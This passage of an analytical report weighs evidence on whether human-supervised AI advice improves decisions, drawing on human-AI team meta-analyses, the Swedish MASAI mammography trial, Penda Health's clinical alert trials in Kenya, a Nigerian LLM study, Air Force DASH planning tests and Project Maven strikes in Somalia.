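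Even an agreement might not cover AI advisers. The group's working description covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. An adviser that lists targets for an officer to approve falls outside that description, even if the officer approves every one. The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI more broadly, including advisers, but its resolutions don't bind states.

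In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty between the United States and China backs this up. The statement excludes a machine that launches on its own, but it doesn't restrict the software a president would use to learn whether missiles are on the way. It also gives neither country a way to check what the other has done.

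The Senate draft has a similar gap. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban using AI to choose targets. A president could therefore make the final decision personally, as both the statement and the draft require, and still rely on an AI adviser for the warning and the list of targets.

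## Do decisions improve when supervised AI advice is put to use?

Rules on military and medical AI are mostly based on the assumption that decisions are safer when a person supervises the software. To test that assumption, researchers have to measure how well people and the AI each do alone, and how well they do together.

### People, AI and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI help. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

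The review expresses these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it.

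The losses came from tasks where people choose between fixed options, such as deciding whether a hotel review is fake (g = −0.27). Accepting or rejecting an adviser's recommendation is also a choice of this kind. On creative tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did better (g = 0.19). Few experiments covered creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

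It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One team of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
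| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the results with the bird photos. If it holds, teams that are less accurate than their AI adviser may also struggle to judge when to trust it.

The 2024 review mostly covers older kinds of AI, and its main result may not have been stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger successor that pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two.

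AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the second model, which they used as an auditor, may make the same errors as the first. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of results at any one hospital or headquarters.

People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 review, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, a pattern the earlier review had not found. Both patterns are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work or offer explanations may differ in other ways too.

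How people and AI exchange information may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Most AI advisers in this field also give one-way advice, so the second result probably applies to them better.

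The most relevant comparison for a team depends on its options. If the law or the patient requires a person to decide, the choice is between a person with AI advice and a person without it, and the advice usually helps. Comparing the assisted person with the AI alone is still useful, because it shows how much good advice the team is failing to use.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI, which is the standard arrangement, or with the help of an AI program. The program first gave each woman's scans a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped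 the radiologists find suspicious areas.

A person therefore still read every scan, and the program determined whether a second person did too. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

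| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. That implies an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so nearly nine women in ten had only one radiologist read their images.

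The trial mainly tested whether this saving would lead to more missed cancers. Doctors diagnosed about 82 women with cancer between screenings in the AI group and about 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse. The data ruled out anything beyond 18% worse, so it narrowly passed.

Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening comes from extra cancers that would not have appeared before the next screening, and some of those might never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer diagnosed afterwards. If the number diagnosed afterwards hadn't changed at all, the share found at screening would still have risen to about 78%. The expert panel considers the extra detections a real benefit because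 most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should help settle whether they are, since fewer cancers should turn up then if the AI found them early.

False alarms don't seem to have increased. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups among the trial's first 80,033 women.

MASAI tested the risk score and the help with detection together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. This design protects the radiologists from following the program's mistakes, but it doesn't reduce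 the amount they have to read.

A software update can also change how many cancers MASAI's reading rule leaves to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the share of those cancers that depend on a single reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%.

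### A second pair of eyes in Kenya

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert was valuable because it led her to collect new evidence that she could judge for herself.

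With the tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes in the patient's record before getting any advice, which reverses the usual order. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checks the entry in the background. A green tick means it has no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice the clinician may ignore. A red pop-up warns of serious problems, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

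*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Nairobi company. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians an AI decision support tool. For the others, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 doctors graded a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

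The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 13%, this implies that the graders found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Even when the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, the graders found an error in 34% of cases. A clinician who takes green as approval will therefore often be wrong, although the graders themselves frequently disagreed about what counted as an error.

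Penda got these results only after changing how it introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could be due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that never saw the alerts. Staff who watched clinicians found that the software had become slow, so the advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group that didn't see the alerts.

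Timing had mattered in earlier tests too. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because acting on every such alert would have required too big a change in how clinicians kept records. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may start ignoring alerts if there are too many.

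However, ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the tool even when it is wrong. Penda could reduce this risk by having doctors review a sample of alerts and counting only the justified ones.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the graders. The graders saw only the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more will tend to improve records whether or not it improves care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

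### Better notes or better care?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted, in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

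Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which seems to contradict these figures. The researchers got that figure after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. But the adjusted result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

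Experts again rated the records of clinicians with the tool more highly. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts (20%), partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the clinician hadn't fully followed the advice. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the larger problem, perhaps partly because the researchers, unlike those in the earlier study, added no incentives to use the tool.

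A study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt grades based on records alone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

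The advice also had mixed effects on laboratory testing. After receiving the model's comments, the health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They followed about a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, even though they had written their own plan first and had learned in training that the model might be wrong.

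The Nigerian result doesn't refute the Kenyan ones, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinicians, used a different tool and couldn't order tests or treat anyone during the study. But the Nigerian result does show that a reader can prefer a plan that is no better for the patient. A model can fill gaps in the written reasoning, but it can't add a symptom the health worker missed.

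### Attack plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI advisers in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The software proposes courses of action, which are plans for what forces to send where and when.

In the 2025 DASH-2 experiment, AI software made recommendations in less than ten seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It describes their accuracy as on par with people's. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

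Days later, Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account, saying that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff but that not all its plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

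The number of plans makes that check difficult. With 6,000 plans for 20 problems, a planner has 300 to consider for each. If 70% are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and reviewing all 300 at one minute each would take five hours. In practice, the team would look at only a few, so the software's ranking would matter more than its overall accuracy. Software that produces 30% invalid plans is safe if it ranks them all at the bottom of the list.

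The next experiment, DASH-3, produced better results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with earlier Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors.

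The gap is striking, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several systems against typical human performance. It also compares software with people, while the Air Force wants to use the two together. The viability figures don't show how often a planner would catch the 3% of the software's plans that are bad, or whether planners would choose a better plan from the software's list than they would have made themselves.

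A workable plan can also have the wrong target, such as a misidentified building. The DASH results are therefore good evidence that software can help produce workable plans faster, but weak evidence about the quality of decisions to attack.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The best public attempt to measure AI-assisted targeting by its results concerns Somalia, where the US military introduced Project Maven in December 2017. At that stage, Maven mainly used computer vision to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared civilian harm in the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after.

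The data comes from Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes. It collects local reports of alleged US strikes and gives a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures from the analysis.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
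| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in deaths per strike explains about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few such strikes (about nine in the first period and 31 in the second), a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

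Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Private contractors also took on more of the work.

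To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know how many civilians would have died under the new rules without it. Suppose that exactly 79 civilians died, the minimum in the Airwars count. If 100 would have died without Maven, it prevented 21 deaths, and if 50 would have died, it led to 29 more deaths. The published counts give no reason to prefer either figure. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and this lack of data.

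The way reports were gathered may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019. All of the "before" period therefore predates the handover to Airwars, and about half of the "after" period follows it. If the later monitoring was more thorough, recorded deaths would have risen even if actual deaths hadn't.

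The totals also depend on which strikes are counted. That page gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, while Shabibi's minimums for just four of those years add up to 104. The minimum of 91 covers strikes that the US has declared or that were likely American, and Shabibi's figure covers alleged strikes, which may explain the difference.

American counts are far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child. AFRICOM has drone footage and intelligence that Airwars lacks, but fewer sources among people on the ground. Since 2025 outsiders have been unable to compare the two sets of counts. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM no longer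 shares casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm.

Shabibi finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, and it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI protects civilians, as a Palantir spokesperson did in response to the analysis. But the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either.

Another weakness of claims about accuracy is that a correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his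 account is true, a test of detection accuracy would still have counted this as a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

### Which results carry over?

Medicine has better evidence partly because it is easier to find out what was true.

| | Breast screening | Clinics in Kenya | DASH experiments | Strikes in Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone learn the outcome? | Usually within two years | Within two weeks, for patients in the trial | No, nobody carries out the plans | Often not |
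| Is there a known right answer? | Yes, for most cancers | Partly, since doctors disagree | For fuel and range, but not for the merit of a plan | Disputed |
| Is someone trying to deceive the adviser? | No | No | Not in earnest | Yes |
| What is public? | Detailed trial results | Detailed trial results | Selected figures | Strike counts, but no current official casualty estimates |

MASAI's error rates don't carry over to targeting, because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can try to fool the software, for example by moving into a building that looks civilian. Its rule of using one reader for low-scoring scans is also risky to copy. The researchers could show that one reader was enough by counting the cancers that surfaced later, but a military often never learns who was in a building it struck. A military could copy the rule more safely in work where it later learns the outcome, such as predicting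 which vehicles will break down.

The lessons from Penda's rollout probably apply elsewhere, because they concern people's habits more than medicine. Military officers are also likely to ignore a warning that comes after they have briefed the commander, or one that appears on every target. A headquarters could count the serious warnings still unresolved when a strike goes ahead, as Penda did with its red alerts. It could also copy the tool's design, so that the analyst writes an assessment first and the software interrupts only for a serious problem, such as a building that nobody has confirmed for years.

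DASH's speed gains should largely hold in a real headquarters, since software doesn't slow down under fire. The 97% figure is less certain and may fall when the data is old or the enemy reacts. The only way to find out is to test the software with outdated files and an opposing team that tries to mislead it.

In the Nigerian study, reviewers who read only the paperwork saw an improvement that doctors who met the patients mostly didn't. A well-organised target file can mislead an inspector in the same way, and an entry that called the Minab school a military site might have done so. A useful evaluation of a military adviser would take a random sample of strikes and check each file against witness accounts, later images and local records of what was there.
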